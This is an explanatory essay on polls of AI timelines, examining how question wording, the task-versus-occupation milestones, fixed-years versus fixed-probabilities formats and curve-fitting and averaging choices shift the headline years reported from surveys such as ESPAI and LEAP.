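# Polls of AI timelines, and what changes when forecasters are asked for their reasons as well as a year

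## What does a poll of AI timelines ask, and what does it leave unasked?

An AI timeline is a person's forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually the ability to do whatever human workers do. Researchers have collected such forecasts by questionnaire since 1972. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the method as asking AI researchers and related experts for probabilities or dates. Their answers depend a good deal on how the question defines the event being forecast, which is called the milestone.

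The best-known of these polls is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she recounts in the project's *FAQ*. News reports tend to reduce each round to a single year, which for the latest round is 2042.

### One respondent's answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of machine-learning researchers in October 2023. The questionnaire said that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They were also told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues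 without a major disruption. They then estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived.

Suppose a respondent answers 5, 20 and 50 years. Her answer contributes only those years, each paired with a probability, to the published forecast. She may have based the 20 on a trend in computing power, a conversation with a colleague, or a feeling that the technology is about a career's length away, but her contribution would be the same in each case.

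This format is the fixed-probabilities question, in which the probabilities are given and the respondent supplies the years. Half of the participants instead got the fixed-years question, which gives three future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years off. The respondent supplies the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each. A colleague with exactly her beliefs would enter perhaps 25%, 50% and 90%. In principle, both formats measure the same opinion, but in practice people's answers to the fixed-years question imply later dates.

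Her three pairs are points on a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each year. The curve can therefore only rise or stay level. Hers passes through 10% in 2028, 50% in 2043 (her median year) and 90% in 2073.

Her median year of 2043 means that she thinks HLMI is as likely to arrive by the end of that year as after it, not that she thinks it will arrive in 2043. She gives a 10% chance that it will arrive after 2073 or never. She also does not consider 2043 the most likely single year. She puts 40% on the fifteen years before it and another 40% on the thirty years after it, so each year in the earlier period is on average twice as likely as each year in the later one.

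The width of a forecaster's probability curve shows her own uncertainty, and its distance from other people's curves shows how much she disagrees with them. A headline year shows neither. For example, two groups of a hundred researchers may well produce similar median years when their answers are pooled, even if everyone in the first group has the same wide curve, while in the second fifty people are nearly certain of the early 2030s and fifty are nearly certain of the 2060s. The first group agrees that the date is uncertain. Most people in the second group think they know it, and at least half of them are wrong.

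Real panels show plenty of disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025, a quarter of one expert panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of very hard mathematical problems) by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. To show this kind of disagreement, Grace and colleagues plot a random handful of individual curves behind their averaged one. They also warn that a reader could mistake the statistical confidence band around the average for a measure of disagreement. The band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because they had reached more people, not because respondents agreed more. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the analyst has "very high" confidence that showing the range of responses is an improvement, and rates the change as highly important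 to how readers understand the results.

The survey asked some participants about a second milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". As with the first milestone, participants were told to exclude jobs where being human is an advantage and to think about feasibility. Before the FAOL question, these participants gave dates for the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), and then for a job they expected to be among the last automated. The forecasts for the two milestones are decades apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why.

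### Half a century of polls

In 1972 Donald Michie, an early British AI researcher, asked people attending a lecture series at University College London when they expected something like human-level machine intelligence. Most thought it was 50 or more years off, or 2022 at the earliest, according to the results he published in 1973. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) count eleven further surveys between 2006 and their own. Baum and colleagues polled only 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common name for AI with roughly human breadth), but they then emailed follow-up questions, and 18 people replied. In 2012–13 Müller and Bostrom gathered 170 responses, over 40% of them from groups connected with AGI conferences. The median answer for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, and the AGI groups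 gave the shortest timelines.

ESPAI changed the scale of these polls. Its team surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that almost all of the questions have stayed the same so that the rounds can be compared. Grace and colleagues give the forecasts for the first three rounds. For the fourth, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the sample size, and Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, gives the forecast years.

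| ESPAI round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2042 figure in the last row is the newest from ESPAI, but it doesn't measure current opinion. The team ran that round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, so the researchers answered before the events of 2025 and most of 2026.

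The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more up to date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project that surveys the same panel every month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Members of the public answer too. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the results of the wave that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Assuming AGI comes before 2100, the median expert's year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047.

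LEAP's milestone differs from ESPAI's HLMI. It requires a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. This bar is lower than ESPAI's in two respects, since it excludes physical work such as plumbing and surgery and allows the machine to cost more than the worker. Yet LEAP's date is later, 2050 rather than 2042. The two polls also surveyed different people at different times, so the eight-year gap does not measure how far two groups disagree about one event.

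### Four things one can ask a forecaster for

A poll can simply ask respondents what year HLMI will arrive. An answer such as "2043" is quick to give and easy to print, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the respondent would be astonished or hardly surprised to see HLMI in 2035.

Asking for a full distribution instead of a single year shows how uncertain forecasters are. The 2016 ESPAI asked in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation of labor. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years. The middle answer alone would hide the 150-year gap between the first and the last. (The 2136 in the table is 120 years out because it comes from averaging whole curves, with both question formats combined.)

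A forecaster's distribution also rests on assumptions about the world and about AI, such as whether reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about this and about dates, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). 52.4% said that a breakthrough was needed. On dates, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, for a total of 66%. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% must have given a near or present date and also said that AGI needs a breakthrough. The poll is too small for its exact figures to be reliable, but it shows that people who give a near date can differ on whether today's methods will be enough.

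Both big surveys ask forecasters for some of their assumptions. LEAP's fourth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, asked for forecasts about whether AI will speed up AI research itself. In spring 2026, LEAP's organisers asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Grace and colleagues asked ESPAI participants how likely they found the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "even chance". But a participant's date and opinion of one argument do not show how the argument bears on the date.

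A forecaster's procedure is the steps that took her from what she believes to the year she gave. In an invented example, a researcher whose median year is 2043 might explain, "I extended the recent trend in what AI can do with software, which took me to 2033, and added ten years because machines that work with their hands are further behind." A second researcher with the same median year might say that 2043 is roughly what everyone else seems to say. A critic can check the first researcher's trend and her added ten years. The second answer mostly repeats other people's forecasts, so it would be a mistake to count it as an independent opinion.

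Grace and colleagues once asked participants how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then extended that rate in a straight line. For someone who had seen a third of the distance covered in ten years, this would leave twenty years to go. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years when the team asked directly about a 50% chance of HLMI and 93 years for FAOL. The method ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. Readers can see this weakness and judge how much it matters because the method's steps are stated, but they can't examine the directly elicited 24-year estimate in the same way.

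There are decent reasons for a large poll to collect only numbers. Busy people abandon long questionnaires, and written answers can't be averaged as numbers can. Grace and colleagues already kept their survey short by giving many questions to random subsets of participants, so of 2,778 people only 1,714 gave dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. LEAP's organisers have accepted more of the burden. Their first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), sets out to learn what experts and the public believe and then adds, "And why do they believe what they do?" Panelists explain their forecasts in their own words, and the organisers analyse these rationales alongside the figures.

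Asking for reasons, even through a comment box, can change how one reads a forecast. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put comment boxes beside the forecasting questions in their 2018 survey, and 54 participants left 119 comments. Fifteen of the 164 people who finished the survey gave at least one forecast of more than 5,000 years. Some participants explained in the comments that their extreme answers meant the scenario would never happen or was impossible. Without the comments, an analyst could only have guessed whether they meant a very distant date or never.

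## How much does the wording of the question move the year?

Researchers with the same beliefs about AI can give dates decades apart if they read different versions of a question. ESPAI shows this well because its organisers assign the versions at random, so the groups should hold much the same opinions on average. When hundreds of people in one group answer very differently from hundreds in another, the difference between the questions is almost certainly the reason.

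### Every task or every occupation

The widest gap is between the survey's milestones of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. The table's years for a 50% chance come from Grace and colleagues for the first three rounds and from Portfolio for the fourth. The last column is the wait for FAOL divided by the wait for HLMI, both counted from the year of the survey.

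| ESPAI round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap in years between the two answers has shrunk since 2022, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present. In proportion to how far away the dates are, the gap is larger than ever.

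The choice of milestone can even determine whether researchers seem to have become more or less bullish. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date became one year earlier, while the FAOL date became 28 years later.

AI Impacts said openly, when it announced the 2023 results, that the two milestones "got very different answers". But most readers only ever see a date for one of them. AI Impacts later looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

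The gap is surprising because, if an occupation is simply a bundle of tasks, FAOL should arrive at the same time as HLMI or slightly earlier. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people can, they can also do a surgeon's job and everyone else's. FAOL could arrive first because some tasks may not belong to any occupation.

Perhaps an occupation is more than its tasks. Somebody also has to decide what to do next, notice when a plan has gone wrong and answer for the result. A respondent who pictures a task as a small, well-specified piece of work may leave this out when thinking about HLMI but include it when thinking about jobs. That would make FAOL later, but it is hard to see why it would account for the full 69 years between the dates given for tasks and occupations. Other answers in the same survey suggest a much shorter delay. When Grace and colleagues asked how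 likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans across all professions 30 years after HLMI, the median answer was 60%.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 round, gives a starker example. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, but a 50% chance of machines being able to do the job of AI researcher only within 109 years. Among North Americans, the figures were 74 years for HLMI and about 124 for AI researchers. HLMI covers every task, including those that make up AI research. Taken at face value, then, these numbers mean that machines will outdo people at every task in AI research but be unable to do the job for another fifty to eighty years. The gap appears even with a single occupation, so it does not depend on the word "all" in "all occupations".

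A second explanation is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People who got the FAOL question could allow for a world war or a collapse of research funding, which would push their dates later.

It is possible to work out roughly how gloomy they would have to be. In the 2023 results, HLMI reaches a 50% chance in 2047, while FAOL has reached only 20% by 2051, according to the figures that AI Impacts gives for the published curves. Suppose the two milestones are really the same event and the instruction makes all the difference. Then the chance of FAOL by 2051 is at least the chance of HLMI by that year, given no disruption, multiplied by the chance of no disruption:

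20% ≥ 50% × (chance of no disruption)

Respondents would therefore need to assign at least a 60% chance to a catastrophe that delays AI research before the middle of the century. Some may well believe this, but it seems unlikely that the average machine-learning researcher does.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) provides a rough check. In a 2019 survey, 289 researchers gave dates for "human-level machine intelligence" without any instruction about disruption, and their aggregate date was 2060. The 2016 ESPAI respondents did get the instruction, and their aggregate date was 2058 when Zhang and colleagues recomputed it by the same method. The comparison isn't clean, because the 2019 definition was also easier to meet, which should have made the date earlier and may have hidden some of the instruction's effect. But an effect of about seventy years would be difficult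 to hide this way.

The FAOL question also came at the end of a series, after questions about four named jobs and one that each respondent expected to be among the last automated. Respondents therefore already had a hard case in mind, and a date that FAOL could not logically precede. People who got the HLMI question had no such prompt and may have pictured typical tasks, not the most difficult ones.

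If this explanation is right, the gap should narrow when HLMI respondents go through the same list of jobs first. It would also mean that FAOL respondents had thought about the hard cases while HLMI respondents had not, and that the HLMI date, which is the one reported in the news, is too early. The strange answers about AI researchers fit this explanation quite well, since respondents know the difficulties of that job firsthand.

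Some respondents may also take "full automation of labor" to mean that machines have actually taken the jobs. The instruction to think about feasibility rules this out, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If professional analysts can read the milestone this way, some respondents filling in a questionnaire between other duties probably did too.

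If some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every job and others estimated when the last employer would adopt them, the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL) would tend to split into two groups. AI Impacts found such a split. For the years 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents put the chance of FAOL near zero and another put it near one, while the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) never divided so sharply. However, the two clusters could equally come from people who understood the question correctly and disagreed about the future.

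Grace and colleagues leave the cause of the gap open, and their design makes it hard to identify. Everyone who got the FAOL question got the occupation wording and the list of jobs, without the instruction about disruption. To find out which of these differences matters, the organisers would have to change one at a time, for example by adding the instruction to the FAOL question for a random half of the group. According to Portfolio, they still called the reason for the gap unclear after the 2024 round and mentioned the different definitions and questions as possible contributors.

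### Supplying the years or supplying the probabilities

The gap between the two question formats is smaller but harder to explain away, because the milestone and its definition stay the same. Respondents supply years in the fixed-probabilities question and probabilities in the fixed-years question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* calls the two "logically equivalent" except that they pick out different points on a person's probability curve. Respondents did not treat them as equivalent in any of the 2016 questions about dates, or in the earlier pilot studies.

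Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. These figures come from fitted curves, but the fitting did not create the difference, which also appears in the raw medians published by AI Impacts. In those medians, the fixed-probabilities group reached a 50% chance after 20 years, while the fixed-years group gave a 30% chance at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years.

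The table below compares the two groups. The median answers in the fixed-probabilities group were 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The values marked "about" lie on straight lines between those points.

| Years after the 2023 survey | Chance of HLMI, fixed-probabilities group | Chance of HLMI, fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | about 77% | 50% |

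A minister who asks whether HLMI will probably exist by 2043 would hear "it could go either way" from the first group and "probably not" from the second.

Nobody seems to know why this happens. People writing down something close to 50% when they are unsure wouldn't explain it, because that would raise the answers for early dates and lower them for late ones, and the fixed-years answers are lower at all three dates. Perhaps people tend to fill an empty box for a number of years with small round numbers, while a printed date makes them ask whether the machine will exist by then. Psychologists who study forecasting had documented differences between the formats before the first ESPAI, but the 2016 team found no clear guidance on which gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

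The effect also appears when the question is about a single job. For the job of retail salesperson, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043, but about 85% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier.

The raw medians for FAOL need careful reading. The fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance by year 70, and the fixed-years group gave only a 10% chance by year 50. One person could consistently hold both views if she expected most of the progress to come between years 50 and 70. The two groups can be compared directly at 10%, which the first reached after 40 years and the second after 50. This difference is real but much smaller than the one for HLMI. A more worrying problem is that the fixed-years question stopped at year 50, when the typical respondent was still at 10%, so beyond that point this half of the FAOL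 forecast depends on how the analysts extend a curve.

The people who run ESPAI deliberately looked for these effects. AI Impacts explains that the team tested questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. They kept several versions of the questions because early rounds had shown that the answers depended on the version. Each participant stays with one format throughout, to avoid confusion.

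Keeping the question versions the same from year to year helps because a bias that is present every year need not spoil a comparison between years. In 2023, even the format that produced later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The choice of format therefore can't explain the shift towards earlier dates in 2023, although it does greatly affect the date itself.

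Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019. They used question format, age, region, citations and other characteristics to predict the logarithm of the number of years each person expected before a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.570, which they describe as timelines 57% shorter. On a logarithmic scale, however, that coefficient means timelines about 57% as long, or 43% shorter. Either figure is a large effect, close to the halving that Grace and colleagues later saw.

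Zhang and colleagues write that question format was the only significant predictor in their full model, although their table also marks undergraduate study in Asia as significant at the 5% level. They ask anyone who cites these results to add that none would survive a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when a researcher tests many variables at once. This caveat would be fairly damaging to a result about region or citation count, but it matters less for question format because the same effect also appeared in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

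### The same people, three years later

If an answer depends so much on the question, forecasters may not hold it firmly. One way to check is to ask the same person the same question again. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey and received 84 replies, 49 of which they could match to a usable earlier forecast. These 49 people read the original HLMI definition, including the instruction about disruption, in the format they had seen before.

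In 2016, the aggregate forecast from this group of 49 people gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2062. In 2019, their forecast moved to 2076. The questions ask about years from now, so about three years of that delay would appear even if everyone had repeated their 2016 answers. That leaves about 11 years of apparent change, which could be due to chance in a group this small. Zhang and colleagues' main tests found no significant difference.

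Tested separately, the two formats gave different results. The fixed-years answers had moved later, with a p-value of 0.03 (a shift at least that large would appear about 3% of the time if opinions had not changed). The fixed-probabilities answers showed no sign of movement, with a p-value of 0.86. The groups were small, and a single result at 0.03 among several tests is weak evidence. But if the result is right, the format affects how people's answers change over time as well as how early or late they are.

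The 2019 survey also changed the wording in a way that should have moved the year but apparently did not. Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, with no condition on cost. This target is clearly easier than ESPAI's HLMI, yet the new respondents' date was 2060, two years later than the 2016 date.

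Given what the 49 recontacted people said, opinion may have turned more pessimistic and cancelled out the effect of the easier definition. Or many respondents may take in the general idea of a machine as good as a human and pay little attention to the exact conditions. If so, a poll's organisers can refine a definition at length without changing what respondents have in mind.

A change of wording does less harm when its direction is known. For narrower achievements, such as writing a bestselling novel, the 2016 respondents had said when a task would be feasible for a well-resourced laboratory. In 2019 the question was when somebody would achieve it and make it public. Since publication can only come after feasibility, the new wording should have produced later dates. For 13 of the 18 milestones that both surveys covered, the dates were earlier instead, and for the novel they moved from 2059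 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues could therefore conclude that, where the date came closer, expectations really had shifted, and by at least as much as the figures show. (Their significance tests for these milestones gave mixed results.)

### Does AGI already exist?

The term "AGI" leaves even more to the respondent's interpretation. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of respondents, just 23 of the 103 researchers, said that AGI already exists, and another 3.9% said that nobody can ever build it.

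According to Playtech, the poll defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those it was originally trained for. This wording leaves open how wide the range must be, whether the system must succeed every time or only more often than the human would, and whether the well-trained human is a competent accountant or somebody who has practised the particular test. Two researchers could therefore agree about every capability of today's best systems, yet one could answer that AGI already exists and the other that it is ten years away.

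This makes the 22.3% hard to interpret. Some of these respondents may believe that current systems can do most intellectual work, while others may have read the definition generously. At least a few people in the poll do seem to have read generously, since 5.9% said that superintelligence, which would have to exceed the best human experts by a wide margin across many fields, also exists already.

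Other definitions leave less room for interpretation. LEAP's specifies which professionals the machine must beat, on what share of their tasks and at what cost, so it would be difficult to claim that a system had met it without pointing to evidence. But a forecast for one precise definition is of little use for predicting when a system will meet another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* emphasises measurable performance on tasks in its definition. It contrasts this with definitions based on a system's ability to pursue goals by itself or on its effect on the economy, and notes that these lead to different forecasts. Readers therefore need to know which definition each headline about "AGI" uses before they can compare when experts expect it.

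### Very small probabilities

Numbers are open to interpretation as well as words. AI Impacts discusses the worry that people unused to thinking in probabilities may write 5% for something they consider extremely unlikely, when 0.01% or even 0.000001% would express their view better. This matters most for ESPAI's questions about human extinction. Answers to those questions showed some stability in 2023, when the medians were 5% for three versions of the question and 10% for the fourth.

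The versions differed in how they described the catastrophe, though, not in how they helped people think about small numbers. Such help may matter far more. In an experiment with members of the public, printing example odds with the question reportedly shifted estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by a factor of almost a million. A shift of a full million would turn 5% into one in 20 million.

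The experiment measured laypeople's estimates of the size of a risk, so it does not show that AI researchers' dates are equally sensitive to wording. A median year cannot move in the same way, because it marks a 50% chance, and people have a much better feel for even odds than for one in a million. Any lesson for timelines applies to the early end of the curve, where a respondent who gives HLMI a 2% chance within the next few years may mean little more than "I doubt it".

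### One event or two?

The best defense of the polls is that the questions about tasks and occupations may describe different events. Grace and colleagues allow for this, saying that participants may see the two as less closely connected than they seem. In that case, forecasting 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations is no more inconsistent than forecasting different years for the first crewed landing on Mars and a permanent city there. Readers would only need to check which event a headline refers to, and those who care about employment might do better to look at the forecast for occupations.

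This reply could account for much of the 69-year gap in 2023, but probably not all of it. Even if a job is more than its tasks, it is hard to believe that a machine that beats AI researchers at every task would arrive fifty years or more before one that can do an AI researcher's job. The reply also doesn't explain the effect of question format. Both groups in 2023 read the same definition of HLMI, but their answers put the 50% date at about 2040 in one format and 2057 in the other. The published year of 2047 combines the two results, and there is still no evidence about which group gave the better forecast.

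## How do thousands of answers become one headline year?

Half of the people who estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive in the 2023 ESPAI answered in years and the other half in probabilities, and an answer of "20 years" cannot be averaged directly with one of "30%". Grace and colleagues therefore turn each person's three answers into a complete probability curve, then average the curves, giving the two question formats equal weight. The headline year is when the averaged curve crosses 50%.

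The team first had to clean the answers. A few people typed 2033 instead of a number of years, so the team subtracted 2023. They read "<20" as 20. Some of the answers from 196 participants gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later year than by an earlier one. That is impossible, so the team removed those answers. They replaced "never" and "infinity" with 100,000,000 years.

Drawing a curve through three points means guessing the respondent's opinion about every other year. The alternative is to publish the raw answers, but these are awkward to compare. "Twenty years from now" meant 2036 in the first round and 2043 in the third. The questions also cover different periods within a single round. The fixed-years question about full automation of labor (FAOL) runs to 50 years, while the one about HLMI stops at 40, because of a mistake in an earlier survey that the organisers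 have kept for consistency.

### Fitting a curve to three points

The organisers have used the same kind of curve since 2016, the gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times. Two numbers determine it, a shape k and a scale θ. The chance that the milestone arrives around year t is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

The scale stretches or squeezes the whole curve along the time axis, and the shape, k, controls how it bends. With k = 1, the milestone is most likely to arrive right away, while with a larger k it is unlikely to arrive at first.

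A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can be fitted exactly to two of a respondent's answers but will match a third only by luck. Sometimes it comes close. If a respondent answers 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, the gamma curve through her last two points gives about 9% at five years, close to her answer of 10%.

A hypothetical respondent might answer 10, 20 and 100 years because he thinks HLMI will probably come fairly soon, but could take most of a century if the current approach fails. The gamma curve through his first two points loses this long tail, reaching 90% after about 35 years and practically 100% by year 100.

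A different curve could fit better at year 100 and worse at years 10 and 20, but the analysts' software would choose it only if it lowered the total squared error. That total is the sum of (p − q)² over the three points, where p is the probability the respondent stated and q is the curve's value in the same year. If the curve reaches 100% where the respondent said 90%, the penalty is only 0.01. Overshooting a 90% answer can never add more than that, because the curve can't go above 100%, and the same limit applies to undershooting a 10% answer. A miss at the 50% point can add up to 0.25. A curve that can't match all three answers therefore tends to miss one of the outer ones.

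Tom Adamczewski found this pattern when he reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts in 2024. Where the gamma curve fitted badly, it usually passed close to two points and missed the third by a wide margin. The missed point was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance that the milestone would be reached within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in several thousand.

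Adamczewski recommends a different penalty, the log loss, which for each point is

−[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

Log loss grows without limit as the curve approaches certainty about something the respondent considers uncertain. Changing a respondent's answer from 90% to 99.98% adds about 26 times as much log loss as changing it from 50% to 60%, although the two changes add about the same squared error.

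He also tried more flexible curves that go through all three points exactly. These come from his own proprietary software, and he makes only modest claims for them. Neither the new penalty nor the new curves changed the averaged forecast much, although he judges that squared error gives extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. Part of the reason may be that a fitted curve usually misses an outer answer by ten percentage points or less, even when it badly misrepresents the person's view. If the curves for 15% of respondents were all ten points too high in the same year, the average would be 1.5 points too high.

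### Averaging the curves

How analysts combine the curves matters more. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 1%, 10% and 95%. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%.

Nobody in this group believes a number close to the mean of 35%. The mean is still a reasonable summary in one sense, because it's the probability a reader would have if she planned to adopt the view of one of the three, picked at random, but hadn't picked yet. The median is one person's actual opinion, but it would stay at 10% even if the third person changed her answer from 95% to 11%.

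Another method converts each probability to odds, so that 1% becomes 1 to 99 and 95% becomes 19 to 1, then multiplies the three odds and takes the cube root. This gives a combined chance of about 22%. Forecasting researchers like this method because it gives extreme answers more weight. If the first person had said 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean would hardly change and the median would stay the same, but the odds method would fall to about 11%. This sensitivity is an advantage only if she can tell a chance of one in a hundred from one in a thousand.

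Adamczewski could not apply it to the survey because, in nearly every year, many respondents' curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the whole product zero.

Averaging years instead of probabilities would let a few extreme answers distort the result. When the team cleaned the answers, it recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years, so three people who expected even odds after 10 years, after 20 years and never would have an average of about 33 million years. The real data have a similar problem. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years. Roughly 850 people answered in that format, so four entries of 100,000,000 would be enough to produce that mean.

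Averaging probabilities avoids this. Grace and colleagues take the mean of all the individual curves in each year, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* did for the first round. Someone who says "never" counts as 0% in 2050, and so does someone who says the year 5000, which is why Grace and colleagues can report that the exact number they substitute for "never" makes no difference.

The sceptics still lower the mean, though. If a fifth of the respondents have curves that stay near zero for centuries, the mean can't reach 80% in that time, however sure the rest are.

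### Three versions of the 2023 forecast

Adamczewski compared the published method with the one he prefers, which takes the median of the curves and pools the answers about tasks (HLMI) with those about occupations (FAOL), giving both equal weight. The table shows the year in which each method reaches a 20%, 50% and 80% chance.

| Version | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
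| Occupations, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations pooled, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

All three rows come from answers researchers gave in October 2023. A journalist could quote "50% by 2047", "50% by 2110" or "80% by 2103" from the table.

On most individual curves, the automation of occupations is close to certain by 2500. A sizeable minority of curves are still far below that, and they hold the mean down for centuries more. This pushes the year out to 2843, even though the typical respondent doesn't expect to wait eight centuries.

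The pooled version has a much narrower range than either of the others because it takes the median. In 2110, the mean curve is at 80% for tasks and 50% for occupations, so pooling the answers with equal weight and taking the mean would give 65%. The median of nearly the same set of curves had already passed 80% in 2103. At the early end, the pooled mean would be higher than the median. It would be at least 35% by 2051, when the median has only just passed 20%.

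For every milestone that Adamczewski plotted, the median makes the group look surer of the date than the mean does. In early years, most people give low probabilities and a few give high ones, which raises the mean above the median. In late years, most people are nearly certain and a few are still doubtful, which lowers the mean below the median. The median is largely unaffected by these few answers in either case.

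He says he has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean, which he also considers a reasonable option. He chose the median largely because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median of the probabilities in each year or the median of the years at each probability. This choice changes the result substantially, while the flexible fitting, the change to the curves he is most confident in, hardly affects it.

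Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from pooling the questions about tasks and occupations. When he keeps them apart, his methods give median years very similar to the published ones. He is moderately confident that the two questions should share a headline year. The survey's organisers allow that they may describe different events, in which case 2073 is the date of neither. He replies that the organisers already blend two question formats whose answers differ greatly, and that anyone who objects to pooling should, to be consistent, separate those too. This is a fair point about consistency, but the two formats are about the same event.

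His better argument is that somebody will make a single headline out of the results, and when there are two dates, people can pick the one that suits them. Grace and colleagues put both dates in their abstract, yet articles that cite the survey's dates mostly give only the one for tasks. A pooled figure would prevent this, but it would also hide the 69-year gap, which shows how firm these opinions are better than any single date does.

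The table's 2110 for occupations is six years earlier than the published 2116, although it uses the same method. Adamczewski doesn't explain the difference, but he wrote entirely new code, and small differences in cleaning or fitting are the likely cause. Minor changes of this kind also moved the 2022 date for tasks, which Grace and colleagues first reported as 2059 and later as 2060. The curve for occupations is fairly flat around 50%. It takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50% and over seven centuries more to reach 80%, so a six-year shift probably reflects a change of less than three percentage points.

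### The spread behind the year

In the middle half of the individual curves in the pooled version, the chance of automation is between 1% and 60% by 2048 and between 25% and 100% by 2103. Adamczewski wanted to shade the area containing most respondents' curves, but a band covering 95% of them would have filled almost the whole plot, so he shaded the middle 50%.

Averaging can cancel out errors when people guess at the same quantity and miss in different directions. Its benefit is less clear when a quarter of people say that something almost certainly won't happen by 2048 and another quarter say that it probably will. Some experts do see a modest chance, but many hold one of these opposite views, so a planner who reads "20% by 2048" could easily mistake the average for agreement.

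Part of this spread comes from pooling answers to different questions, not from disagreement about AI. Someone who was asked about occupations in the fixed-years format might have given a far higher probability if asked the other question in the other format. Adamczewski grants that a purist would call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

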